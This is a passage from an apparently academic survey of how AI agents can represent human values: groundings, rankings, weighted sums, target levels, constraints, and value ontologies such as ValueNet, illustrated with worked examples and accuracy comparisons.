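| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The city route is better for efficiency and the motorway is better for sustainability. The grounding function doesn't determine which one the driver should take, since that also depends on how much they care about each value.

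For a longer sequence of decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score each pair of a state and an action and add up the scores, so a trip's sustainability is the sum of the scores for its road segments. A good action can then make up for a bad one. This would help with the person who drives to work in a storm and later gives up a weekend trip by car, as long as the sequence includes both decisions. But it can also allow compensation where none is appropriate. For example, if honesty were one of the values, enough honest statements would outweigh a serious lie.

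Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a setting understands the values in roughly the same way and that people differ only in how important they find them. This makes their priorities comparable. If two drivers measured sustainability differently, the one who gave it a higher weight might not care about it more. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption can fail and give the two meanings of fairness in uHelp as an example. A program for both communities would need two grounding functions, which, unlike a taxonomy, would not show how the two meanings are related.

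They also apply the method to a simulated fire in a high-rise building, using the values of professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (trying to save as many lives as possible, even under dangerous conditions). The model has seven actions and 1,200 states, which record details such as the intensity of the fire, the readiness of the equipment and the firefighter's health. Each pair of state and action has a score from −1 to 1 for each value. Evacuating the occupants scores highly for proximity, but may score poorly for professionalism if the fire is intense and the crew knows little about the building.

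The scores in this simulation come from an invented scenario, so the experiment can test whether software recovers a known grounding, but not whether real firefighters would agree with it. Osman and d'Inverno have also worked with a fire department in Barcelona, where the institution supplied some of the values in advance, but they describe this work only briefly. There is therefore even less evidence for firefighting than for the hospital.

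### Who writes the conditions?

Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the labels and engineers to define the properties, which gives engineers a great deal of influence. A community may vote for reciprocity, but an engineer then chooses whether to count offers of help or help actually given, and that choice can determine who is allowed to ask for more. The community would have no reason to object to the label and might never see how reciprocity is counted.

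The main reply is that people can at least challenge an explicit condition. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring the safety of AI in healthcare, also argues this, but warns that the written principles developers use to guide language models are too general to produce clinically appropriate behaviour reliably. The argument for openness therefore applies more to property nodes than to labels, since many people would dispute a particular way of counting requests even though hardly anyone would dispute "fairness".

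Asking stakeholders to write the conditions themselves is unlikely to work. Osman and d'Inverno found that the doctors were willing to specify concepts, relations and their importance, and even proposed adding cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life to the four principles. But they don't expect most users of an app to have the time or ability to do this. They suggest that AI could learn a taxonomy from past interactions, and people could then approve or reject parts of it. This would save work, but designers should probably ask people about specific members or patients for whom the condition gives a surprising result, rather than ask them to approve a label.

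### Meeting the condition without respecting the value

A condition usually measures a proxy, something that stands in for the value. In uHelp, the number of offers is a proxy for willingness to help. A member could offer help only when nobody is likely to need it, and so earn the right to make requests without doing any work. The condition would hold, but the other members would regard this person as greedy. Conversely, someone with a broken ankle may ask for help ten times in a month and offer none, which violates the condition but probably not the group's idea of fairness.

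*Alignment Plausibility* raises a similar problem with the signals used to train AI systems, such as user preferences, which match developers' intentions only imperfectly. It recommends defining the values explicitly instead. Explicit definitions help people see what the system is supposed to do, but a written condition can also be a poor proxy.

Designers can make a proxy more accurate by adding conditions. For example, the app could count only offers that match a request, or excuse members who are ill. But each condition requires more data, and recording why every member needs help improves the measure of fairness while reducing privacy. Some conditions also reintroduce an earlier problem, since counting only accepted offers again puts members whom nobody chooses at a disadvantage.

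The harm a poor proxy does depends on how the program uses it. If the app refuses requests from members who fail the condition, members have a strong reason to make empty offers, and the member with the broken ankle gets no help. If the app only shows the numbers to a coordinator, the coordinator can ask what happened, so a proxy that is too crude for deciding requests may still be good enough for identifying cases that deserve attention.

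### Values that resist a finite list

A more fundamental objection is that no finite list of conditions can capture some values. The clearest example is justice at Hospital del Mar, where months of discussion produced no norms for it. Autonomy has norms, but the program relies on staff to judge whether they were respected, so the formula leaves out much of what autonomy means. Tzeng and Dignum's point that designers would need an exhaustive set of rules also applies here.

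Osman and d'Inverno can reply that a grounding has to work only in its own context. The even-workload condition needs to define fairness only for one group of volunteers and their tasks. A taxonomy can also include labels without conditions, such as fair reward, to remind people that something is missing. However, such a label has no effect on what the program does. If the app enforces an even workload and ignores fair reward, it will in practice treat fairness as an even workload.

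They also reply that people can revise the taxonomy. Following the ethicist Ibo van de Poel, they note that new values can emerge, that a value can become more or less relevant or important, and that people can change how they understand it or translate it into requirements. Designers can represent these changes by adding nodes or adjusting importances. In one scenario, uHelp starts with the condition that counts how often others chose a member to help. After it blocks willing volunteers, the developers add the condition that counts offers.

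Developers can correct a wrong condition only if someone notices it. Members of a mutual-aid group will probably complain when the app refuses their requests, and the developers can correct the formula within days. A patient who is too ill to object can't report that the staff ignored a refusal, and nobody else would have a reason to check a record that shows three 1s for autonomy. A hospital therefore has to test its conditions on difficult cases before using them, including cases where the staff explain everything and then overrule the patient.

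## Should a value be encoded as an ordering, a utility, a goal or a constraint?

A grounding lets a program score each option on each value, but the program still has to choose when no option is best on every value. Suppose a home-care assistant is planning the week of an older man who falls easily and likes to go out alone. It has three plans, each with one satisfaction degree from 0 to 1 for his safety and another for his autonomy.

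| Plan | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A: he goes out only with a carer | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: he goes out alone on agreed routes | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: he goes out alone whenever he likes | 0.5 | 0.9 |

No plan beats another on both values. Researchers have encoded values in at least five ways, which lead to different plans even with the same scores.

| Encoding | Rule in this case | Plan |
|---|---|---|
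| Ranking | Safety first, with autonomy only to break ties | A |
| Graded preference | Average the differences in safety and autonomy | C |
| Weighted sum | Equal weights | C |
| Target level | Targets of 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for autonomy, least total shortfall | B |
| Hard constraint | Safety of at least 0.6, then as much autonomy as possible | B |

A developer who picks an encoding because it is easy to program may therefore be deciding whether the man can go out alone.

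### Rankings with promote and demote labels

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) defines a value system as a finite set of values with a total pre-order, which is a ranking that includes every value and allows ties. In its example, an agent ranks safety above good conditions and good conditions above privacy. A separate function labels the transitions that matter to each value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, write this function as:

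δ(s, s′, v) ∈ {+, −, =}

The label is + if moving from state s to state s′ promotes the value v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither.

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* uses rankings of values to settle disputes between arguments. Each argument advances a value, and an attack on it fails if its value ranks above the attacker's. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, Sarah can't go on holiday if she buys a new car, but she can ignore this objection to the holiday if she prefers it to the car.

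Some arguments succeed under every ranking of values. Suppose two arguments appeal to safety and one to autonomy, and they attack each other in a circle. If autonomy ranks higher, the attack on the autonomy argument fails. If safety ranks higher, the autonomy argument can't defeat the safety argument it attacks, and that argument then defeats the other safety argument, which is the one attacking the autonomy argument. The autonomy argument succeeds in both cases, so the program can accept it without anyone supplying a ranking.

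Atkinson and Bench-Capon also apply a ranking of values to an old puzzle. A farmer has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of them. If the farmer leaves them together, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. The farmer cares most about keeping all three, then about making progress, then about the dog's company. At the start, rowing the chicken across is the only action that promotes a value without demoting a higher one. Later, taking the seeds or the dog would be progress, so the farmer takes the dog for company. The farmer solves the puzzle without planning ahead, though partly because "progress" already penalises returning to an earlier state.

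Labels contain less information than the scores in the home-care example. If the man's current arrangement scores 0.55 for safety and 0.5 for autonomy, plans A and B both promote safety, but only B also promotes autonomy. An agent that uses only the labels would choose B, even if it ranks safety first. If the current arrangement instead scores 0.4 and 0.1, all three plans promote both values, so the labels don't distinguish between them.

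Rankings are easy for people to provide, because they only have to put the values in order and judge the direction of each change. But rankings allow no trade-offs between values. If safety ranks first, a plan that scores 0.91 for safety and 0 for autonomy would beat plan A.

### Graded preferences between states

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, replace the three labels with a number. For an agent α and a value v, they define a preference between any two states:

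Prf(s, s′) ∈ [−1, 1]

A positive number means that α prefers s′ to s with respect to v, a negative number means the reverse, and 0 means that α finds them equally good. For someone who values equality between women and men, a move to a state with equal pay would get a positive number.

They illustrate the definition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players gain 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gets nothing. The state consists of the players' accumulated gains, x and y. One formula expresses a strong commitment to equality:

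Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

If the players have 3 and 12 and the poorer one gains 9, the inequality falls from 0.75 to 0, so the preference is 0.75. Another formula is for a player who cares only about their own gain:

Prf(s, s′) = (x′ − x) / max(x′, x)

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Sierra and colleagues describe a third player, who prefers a higher personal gain only if equality does not fall. Their formula for this player subtracts half the other player's proportional change from half the player's own. If the player's gain rises from 3 to 12 while the other's stays at 3, the formula gives a positive score of 0.375, although the players have become much less equal.

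People could supply the numbers directly, but for a model with 1,000 states they would have to compare 499,500 pairs of states for each value. Sierra and colleagues therefore want preferences to depend on properties of the states, such as equal pay. They leave the general form of that dependence to future work.

In the home-care example, a simple method is to take the difference in each score and average the differences. Moving from A to C changes safety by −0.4 and autonomy by 0.7, an average of 0.15. Moving from B to C gives an average of 0.05, so the agent chooses C.

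### When do pairwise numbers fit a single utility?

A utility function u assigns each state one number. The definition of Prf does not guarantee that each preference is a difference in utility, Prf(s, t) = u(t) − u(s), and the own-gain formula violates this equation.

A player who has 3 can reach 12 in one round by gaining 9, which scores 9/12, or 0.75. Getting there in two rounds, by gaining 3 and then 6, scores 3/6 and then 6/12, for a total of 1. No utility function can place 12 both 0.75 and 1 above 3. When a program adds or averages scores along a path, as Sierra and colleagues do to rate norms, the result therefore depends on how many steps the player took.

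The numbers fit a utility function exactly when, for all states s, t and w:

Prf(s, t) + Prf(t, w) = Prf(s, w)

This condition is enough because any state r can serve as a reference point, with u(s) defined as Prf(r, s). The condition requires that Prf(r, s) + Prf(s, t) = Prf(r, t), so Prf(s, t) must equal u(t) − u(s). The equality formula satisfies the condition because it subtracts the inequality in one state from the inequality in the other. Since no preference can exceed 1, the best and worst states can differ by at most 1 in utility.

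An agent that fails the test can still have coherent preferences. The own-gain formula always favours the larger gain, so a utility function can represent the order of the states, but not the sizes of the differences between them. A designer could repair the formula by using the logarithm of x′/x, which adds up correctly but can exceed 1 and is undefined for a player with no gains.

The test is harder to apply when some comparisons are missing, because the scores around every closed loop have to add up to 0, not just those around triangles. Suppose someone has compared four states only in a ring, and each state scores 0.2 higher than the one before. There is no triangle to check, since no three of the states have all been compared with each other. But the scores around the ring add up to 0.8, which rules out a utility function.

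Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, measure how poorly a single ranking fits a set of comparisons. Their method finds the scores that best fit the comparisons by least squares, then splits the remainder into inconsistencies among three options and inconsistencies around longer loops. If the remainder is large, a single ranking would be misleading. Jiang and colleagues add that loops aren't necessarily mistakes, since even one person can produce them by judging options on several criteria.

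### Utilities and weighted sums

The most common utility for several values is a weighted sum. If A₁(e) to Aₘ(e) are the scores of an option e for m values, its utility is:

U(e) = w₁A₁(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues weight values in their example of a driver who chooses between a faster route through the city and a motorway that uses less fuel. With a weight of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, the city route scores −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The driver takes the motorway even though efficiency is the more important value, because the large saving in fuel outweighs the small loss of time. If the values were instead ranked with efficiency first, the driver would take the city route.

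Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units. If a developer converts the travel times from hours to minutes but keeps the weights, the scores become −218 and −253.2 and the driver goes through the city. Asking people how important efficiency is, without mentioning units, won't produce a usable weight.

Some reasonable choices don't fit any set of weights. In the home-care example, the agent picks C if safety has less than about 64% of the total weight, and A if it has more. It never picks B, because following plan C for three weeks out of four and plan A for the fourth would average 0.6 for safety and 0.725 for autonomy, which is slightly better than B. The man may still prefer B to three weeks of freedom and one of supervision. A different utility function, such as one that judges each plan by its lower score, can express this. It gives 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and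 0.5 for C.

A weighted sum also has no satiation, the point at which more of something stops mattering. Raising safety from 0.9 to 1 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Norm promotion functions

Weighted sums can also help select rules for a whole society. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) starts from two scores between −1 and 1 for each action and value, one for how praiseworthy it is to do the action and one for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. The two scores can't both be positive.

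The norm promotion function turns these judgements into a score for a norm:

promotion of an obligation = (judgement of doing − judgement of skipping) / 2

A prohibition of an action gets the opposite score to an obligation to perform it. A permission gets the obligation's score multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, which the decision maker chooses.

In one example, agents come across rubbish in their path. Clearing it scores 0.8 for civility, but leaving it scores 0 because the rubbish isn't theirs. The obligation to clear it therefore scores 0.4. Scoring the action and its omission separately lets the encoding represent good deeds that an agent can't be blamed for skipping, which a single promote label can't do.

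| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total, with civility counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clear rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clear all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The method selects the obligation to clear rubbish in one's way. It derives the double weight from a ranking that puts civility first, so people rank the values and judge each action but don't set any weights.

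### Target levels

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, encode a value as a level that an agent tries to restore. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which declines over time if nothing promotes the value. The agent chooses the plan that minimises:

Σ sal(v) × (max(T(v) − S(v), 0))²

Here S(v) includes the plan's effects, and the salience, sal(v), measures how relevant the value is to the task. Squaring makes a shortfall of 40 count four times as much as one of 20. Anything above the target is ignored, so this encoding has satiation built in.

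Targets resemble goals, but because S(v) declines, an agent never finishes satisfying a value. The encoding also links decisions over time. In Cranefield and colleagues' example, someone who is losing weight can eat cake on their birthday, but would do better to walk to the shop for it than to drive.

In the home-care example, plan A misses the autonomy target by 0.4, while plans B and C miss the safety target by 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Plan B is best whether or not the program squares the shortfalls. But the result depends on the targets. Raising the autonomy target from 0.6 to 0.9 would make plan C the best.

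The paper's main example is a care robot that chooses a meal. The user starts at 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. All four values have a target of 100 and are equally salient. The table shows each meal's effects and the total of the squared shortfalls.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
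| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that their software chose the local pizza, but the frozen meal is clearly better by the printed formula and numbers. The pizza's advantage is that the user wants it, but desire is already above its target, so this advantage doesn't count. The published numbers or the program probably contain a mistake. The example still illustrates the encoding well, because anyone can check a decision with a few subtractions.

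This encoding needs more input than the others because someone has to set a target, starting level, rate of decline and salience for every value, and estimate the effects of every plan on the same scale. It still uses a sum to weigh values below their targets against each other, so the problem with units remains.

Following Schwartz's circle, Cranefield and colleagues also require that two conflicting values are never both important. This would exclude the older man, who wants both security and self-direction, although Schwartz's data don't rule out such people.

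### Hard constraints

A hard constraint rules out every option that scores below a threshold θ:

an option e is allowed only if A_v(e) ≥ θ

The agent then chooses among the remaining options by some other rule. Serramia and colleagues describe a 2004 proposal by Floridi and Sanders that uses thresholds this way, so that an agent is morally good only if all its actions respect the threshold.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon include thresholds in a model of working hours. An hourly-paid employee works eight hours a day, which leaves 16 free, and the employer offers a ninth hour. An employee who needs at least 16 free hours refuses, even if money ranks above leisure. Thresholds can also produce satiation, so that an employee who only wants enough money, and already has it, gains nothing from the extra hour. A pay rise may lead someone who always wants more leisure to work less, because they can earn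 enough in fewer hours.

Constraints are attractive because they rule out an action however well it serves other values. Serramia and colleagues apply their weighted sum to answers from a 2017 survey and find that the norms most aligned with Albanian values would prohibit adoption by same-sex couples. On average, both religious and non-religious respondents judged such adoption negatively. They present this result as an illustration of the method and acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian. A designer who wants to guarantee equal treatment whatever the majority thinks would have to add it as a constraint.

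The disadvantage of a constraint is that small changes in the threshold can have large effects. With a minimum of 0.5 for safety, the home-care assistant picks plan C. At 0.6 it picks B, at 0.61 it picks A, and at 0.95 it has no plan left and needs a fallback. People need to supply only one number for a constraint, but they have to be much surer of it than of a target, where missing by 0.01 hardly matters.

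Constraints probably suit values made up of duties, such as the rule at Hospital del Mar that staff must not coerce patients. They suit safety less well when every option carries some risk.

### Does a preference still give a reason?

Sierra and colleagues define values as preferences over states, whereas Atkinson and Bench-Capon use values to explain why an agent wants a state. In their scheme, an agent argues that in the current circumstances it should perform an action, which will lead to new circumstances, achieve a goal and so promote a value. For example, someone in a bar might order a lager to quench their thirst, which will make them happier. If the bar has run out of lager, an agent that knows why the customer wanted one can suggest water, but an agent that knows only that the customer prefers having a lager to not having one can't.

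Reasons are also useful when people disagree. In another of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples, Mary and Jane can each take a job abroad that would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners. Both value happiness, but Jane has a rule that success promotes it and Mary has a rule that separation demotes it. Because the program stores these rules, Mary can ask Jane whether she will really be happy in a long-distance relationship. If it stored only Jane's preference as 0.5 and Mary's as −0.5, it would show that they disagree but not why.

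Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences alone represent what people value poorly. But Sierra and colleagues keep a separate preference for each value and tie it to relevant properties, so their agent could explain that it prefers a state because the pay gap is smaller. A program loses much more when it combines the values into one number and discards the parts.

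Preferences over states leave out reasons for or against an action itself, such as a patient's refusal of a sedative, unless the state records them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's labels have the same weakness, because they depend only on the states before and after an action. In Serramia and colleagues' method, the judgements apply to the actions themselves.

### Values without a common measure

Sierra and colleagues take a consequentialist view, in which a value's worth lies in the outcomes of actions aligned with it. They admit in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that can be compared by a common measure. They add that designers can still choose how to combine the values.

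*The Specification Trap* (2025) rejects that commitment, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. On this view, more research could not find the correct weights for safety and autonomy, because none exist.

Even if Berlin is right that some values can't be measured on a common scale, the home-care assistant still has to act. Its designers can use weights to record a compromise that people have accepted for one setting, without claiming that the weights are the true exchange rate between values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that learning a single reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make their values comparable. Rankings and constraints also require a judgment about how values compare, since someone has to decide that safety always comes first or that 0.6 is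 safe enough.

Learning the weights from behaviour is also difficult because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues, behaviour rarely shows whether a person finds two options incommensurable, finds them equally good or is unsure which is better. If the man chooses B one week and C the next, a program that fits a utility function may conclude that he finds them equally good. The assistant could test this by improving B slightly, for example by adding a route he likes. If he found the plans equally good, he should now choose B every time. If he still hesitates, he probably didn't find them equally good, but the test doesn't show whether he is unsure or unable to compare them.

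Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest encodings that leave some options unranked, such as partial orders or utilities that keep a separate number for each value. In the home-care example, a partial order that prefers one plan to another only if it is at least as good on both values would not rule out any of the three plans. Serramia and colleagues avoid partial orders because their method would need arbitrary assumptions about values that nobody has ranked against each other. Needing such assumptions is a serious drawback for a program that has to decide alone, but the home-care assistant can show the man all three plans and let him choose.

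## What do ontologies and knowledge graphs of values add?

The encodings in the home-care example treat safety and autonomy as names with numbers attached. An ontology also defines how such names relate to each other. It is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, and a knowledge graph is a set of facts stated in that vocabulary. In this example, the first three lines belong to an ontology and the fourth to a knowledge graph:

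1. Benevolence is a kind of self-transcendence value.
2. Power is a kind of self-enhancement value.
3. Self-transcendence values oppose self-enhancement values.
4. Ana's offer to lend chairs expresses benevolence.

A program can infer from the four lines that Ana's offer expresses a self-transcendence value and that power is among the values opposed to that value, though neither conclusion is stated there. It could not infer how "benevolence" and "power" are related from a plain list containing both. If a developer later adds that achievement is a self-enhancement value, the program can infer that achievement opposes benevolence too.

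### How ValueNet is built

*Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) presents an ontology with separate modules for Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory. In a doctoral thesis, De Giorgis explains that both theories aim to apply across cultures and that researchers have tested them extensively with questionnaires.

The Schwartz module arranges Schwartz's 19 refined values under 12 broader values and the four higher-order groups. It defines each group by its focus (whether the person or society benefits most) and its attitude (growth or protection against anxiety).

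| Higher-order group | Focus | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Personal | Growth |
| Self-enhancement | Personal | Either |
| Conservation | Either | Protection |
| Self-transcendence | Social | Growth |

The definitions are logical conditions in OWL, a standard language for ontologies. For self-transcendence, the condition on focus is:

(focus some SocialFocus) and (focus only SocialFocus)

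The first part requires at least one social focus, and the second rules out any other kind of focus. Specific values inherit the conditions of their group, so a program can infer that benevolence has a social focus without a separate entry for that fact.

The module for Moral Foundations Theory is simpler. It contains six pairs of a value and its violation, such as care and harm. The pair of liberty and oppression was added to the theory later.

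Both modules build on a third, ValueCore, which treats every value as a frame. A frame is a typical situation with roles for the people and things involved. The word "victim", for example, makes sense only if someone has suffered harm. Frames connect values to language because ValueNet extends Framester, a large graph that links frames to factual databases and to dictionaries such as WordNet, which separates the senses of English words. A further module, MFTriggers, lists the frames, word senses and facts that evoke each value in Moral Foundations Theory.

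ValueCore also distinguishes between recognising a value in something, being committed to the value and judging something by it. In the example of the journalist who reports a minister's appeal to security, this could let a program record that the journalist recognises the value and the minister is committed to it.

De Giorgis and colleagues illustrate these distinctions with two gallery visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, who died blowing up a tunnel to stop enemy soldiers. One visitor admires his patriotism, while the other puts self-preservation first. The ontology classifies patriotism under both caring and the security of society, and self-preservation under self-direction. A program can therefore infer that the visitors' values conflict.

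This inference depends on how someone has classified the two words. Self-preservation seems closer to personal security than to self-direction. If it were classified under personal security, it would share a higher-order group with the security of society, and the visitors' values would no longer be on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

### From a sentence to a value

De Giorgis and colleagues trace the sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship" through three steps:

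1. A tool called FRED converts the sentence into a graph and identifies the sense of each word, such as the first noun sense of "protest" in WordNet.
2. The program looks up every item and link from this graph in MFTriggers. "Protest" triggers subversion and "dictatorship" triggers oppression.
3. For each match, the program adds a statement to the graph that links the word to the value or violation.

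The result shows which word led to each label, but both labels are violations, even though the speakers presumably want liberty. The program looks up each item separately, so "against" does not change the labels. It could use the ontology to get from oppression to its opposite, liberty, but it would first have to recognise that the speakers reject oppression. *Uncovering Values* (Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2022) leaves negation to future work.

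The way researchers collect triggers can also introduce errors. *That's All Folks* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023) extended ValueNet with more than 300 everyday values, mainly from lists on seven web pages. The lists describe one of these values, risk, as a willingness to take chances. A search for "risk" returns frames such as "daring" and "endangering". A person selects the relevant frames, and software then adds the words that evoke them, such as "gamble" and "venture".

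One Reddit commenter argues that stealing a politician's data to influence an election is more dangerous than voting for a flawed man. The program labels the comment with the value of risk because of the word "dangerous", although the commenter is warning against a danger. It also adds the value of learning because it misreads "course" in a phrase about the course of the election.

### How accurate is the lookup?

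Asprino and colleagues tested the lookup on 6,075 tweets that people had labelled using Moral Foundations Theory. They compared it with a language model trained, without any labelled tweets, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average F1, weighted by how common each label is, was 0.44 for the lookup, 0.45 for the best version of the language model and 0.27 for random guessing.

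The near tie is due in large part to the most common label, "non-moral", on which the lookup scored 0.65. The simple average over the ten moral labels is 0.27 for the lookup, 0.32 for the language model and 0.10 for guessing. Of these labels, the lookup did best on harm (0.50) and worst on authority (0.11).

Some of the program's errors come from treating a topic as a value. One tweet condemned anti-Islam bigotry and pointed out that most victims of ISIS are Muslims. The program correctly found cheating and harm, but it also added purity because "Muslim" is linked to religion. A developer can see what triggered the error and remove it.

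In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested six larger language models on Reddit comments. All six outperformed the older type of language model that had roughly tied with the lookup, and GPT-4 did best. The lookup was tested on different data, so the comparison with it is indirect, but accuracy is probably no longer a good reason to choose the lookup.

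The test of the everyday values is harder to interpret. The program found at least one of them in 855 of 944 annotated items, whereas people had found a moral foundation in only 228. De Giorgis and Gangemi regard this as a significant gain in information, but nobody had labelled the everyday values, so the program's answers could not be checked. A program that assigned risk to every item would have found a value in all 944. The items also cover only 306 different sentences, because several people annotated each one.

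### Combining the ontology with machine learning

In *Explainable Moral Values* (2024), Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues used ValueNet in a neuro-symbolic system, which combines logical definitions with machine learning. They represented each of ten values and violations by the roles in its frame, 51 on average. A reasoner called sandra then estimated how well the roles in a sentence matched those of each value. For instance, if fairness required only a suspect and some charges, a sentence about a man imprisoned on certain charges would match it fully.

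For data, the researchers asked the language model Mistral 7B to write 10,000 sentences and label the roles in each. Every prompt included three example sentences that expressed one of the ten values, but the prompt did not mention values. After removing faulty output, the researchers had 6,844 sentences. They treated the value expressed by the examples as the correct label for each new sentence, although nobody checked whether the sentence expressed it.

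The labelled value was sandra's best match for only 30% of the sentences, partly because different values share many roles. The researchers therefore trained eight kinds of classifier on two thirds of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The classifiers used sandra's ten scores, word statistics, sentence vectors from Sentence-BERT, or a combination. The table gives the accuracy of three of these classifiers; guessing would score about 0.10.

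| Input | Decision tree | Logistic regression | LightGBM (many trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandra | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Words | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Words and sandra | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Sentence-BERT and sandra | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Adding sandra's scores helped in every case shown, and 0.62 was the best result in the study. However, sandra's scores used information that the other inputs lacked, because Mistral had labelled the roles while writing the sentences. A resident's comment would come without such labels, and a program that added them would make mistakes. The study also did not compare the system with a language model prompted or fine-tuned to detect values. The system has no "non-moral" label, so it would assign a value even to a sentence like "The meeting starts at nine".

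The explanations are not always helpful either. With logistic regression, people can see how much each word and each of sandra's scores contributes to a label. The name "John" counted as evidence for several values, an accident of how Mistral wrote the sentences. A good match with care was the strongest evidence for subversion, and only authority had its own score among its ten most important inputs. LightGBM was more accurate but typically uses tens of thousands of trees, too many for anyone to follow. Lazzari and colleagues suggest using the odd results to find gaps in ValueNet, which seems more realistic than using them to explain labels to the public.

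### Other ontologies and graphs

Several other projects represent values as graphs. In *Knowledge Graphs meet Moral Values*, Hulpuș, Kobbe and colleagues (2020) scored concepts in existing knowledge graphs by their relevance to each moral foundation. With such scores, a system could treat "Muslim" as weak evidence of the purity foundation instead of automatically triggering it.

Michael De Bellis's *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (2019) is based on the hypothesis that people have an innate grammar of morality. It covers the golden rule, utilitarianism and Moral Foundations Theory. De Giorgis decided against reusing the ontology, partly because it lists evil, fair, utility and truth as moral values without explaining which theory they come from.

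In *A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time*, Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues (2023) describe a graph for the VAST project, which studies how people interpret values in Greek tragedies, early scientific works and fairy tales. They criticise ValueNet for ignoring differences in how people perceive values. Their graph records who saw which value in a text, where and when, so it can hold conflicting interpretations. The same design could record that the single mothers using uHelp connect fairness with reciprocity, while the older people's group connects it with an even workload.

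Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues present the ontology closest to agent design in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (2024). Their ontology reuses Schwartz's values from ValueNet and adds agents, norms, outcomes and contexts. To test it, they encoded three published theories, including Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies with checkable conditions.

| Resource | Values | Main relations | Evaluation |
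|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | Schwartz's 19 and six moral foundations | Kind of, opposed to, triggered by | Labelled tweets |
| Everyday values | More than 300 | Triggered by, some links to both theories | Number of detections |
| VAST | Schwartz's, EU values and users' own terms | Perceived by, broader than, in conflict with | Sample activities |
| Value awareness ontology | Schwartz's and those in three agent theories | Held by, promoted by, more important than | Encoding of three theories |

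Language models can now produce such graphs in minutes. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) includes a prompt for identifying which of 17 values influence which others, based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. The prompt's instruction to list as many relevant links as possible may encourage doubtful ones, and the list of values includes anxiety disorder, which is not a value. Huang and colleagues' tree of values from conversations with Claude is much larger, but a tree only places narrow values under broader ones. The researchers added statistical tests of co-occurrence to show how values relate to tasks and to what users care about.

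### Can one graph hold rival theories?

Developers often want to reuse values from one project in another and to search across theories. ValueNet partly makes this possible. Its versions of Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory both build on ValueCore, so a program can search for every value linked to Micca's action and find patriotism from the former and liberty from the latter. But ValueCore defines only what a value is, so the program can't determine whether patriotism and liberty are two names for the same concern.

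Adding links between the theories would be difficult because their values do not correspond one to one. Authority in Moral Foundations Theory, which concerns respect for hierarchy, resembles conformity for those who obey and power for those who give orders. De Giorgis and Gangemi aligned their everyday values with the two theories only "where possible".

Opposition also means something different in each theory. Moral Foundations Theory opposes care to harm, which is a violation of care, whereas Schwartz opposes benevolence to achievement, which is a value many decent people hold. If a developer equated care with benevolence and merged the two kinds of opposition, a program could infer that ambitious people favour harm. ValueNet avoids this by using a separate opposition relation for each theory.

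Even within one theory, relations between values can mislead when used as strict rules. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* found that using the higher-order groups as hard filters made classifiers worse, while adjusting the threshold for each label improved macro-F1 by up to 0.05. It is probably safer to use the relations to describe a classifier's results than to override them.

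### From a graph to a decision

A graph can record that autonomy belongs to self-direction and that self-direction tends to conflict with security. The home-care assistant could use these relations to help explain to the older man why no plan is best for both values. To choose a plan, it also needs information about how much each value matters to him.

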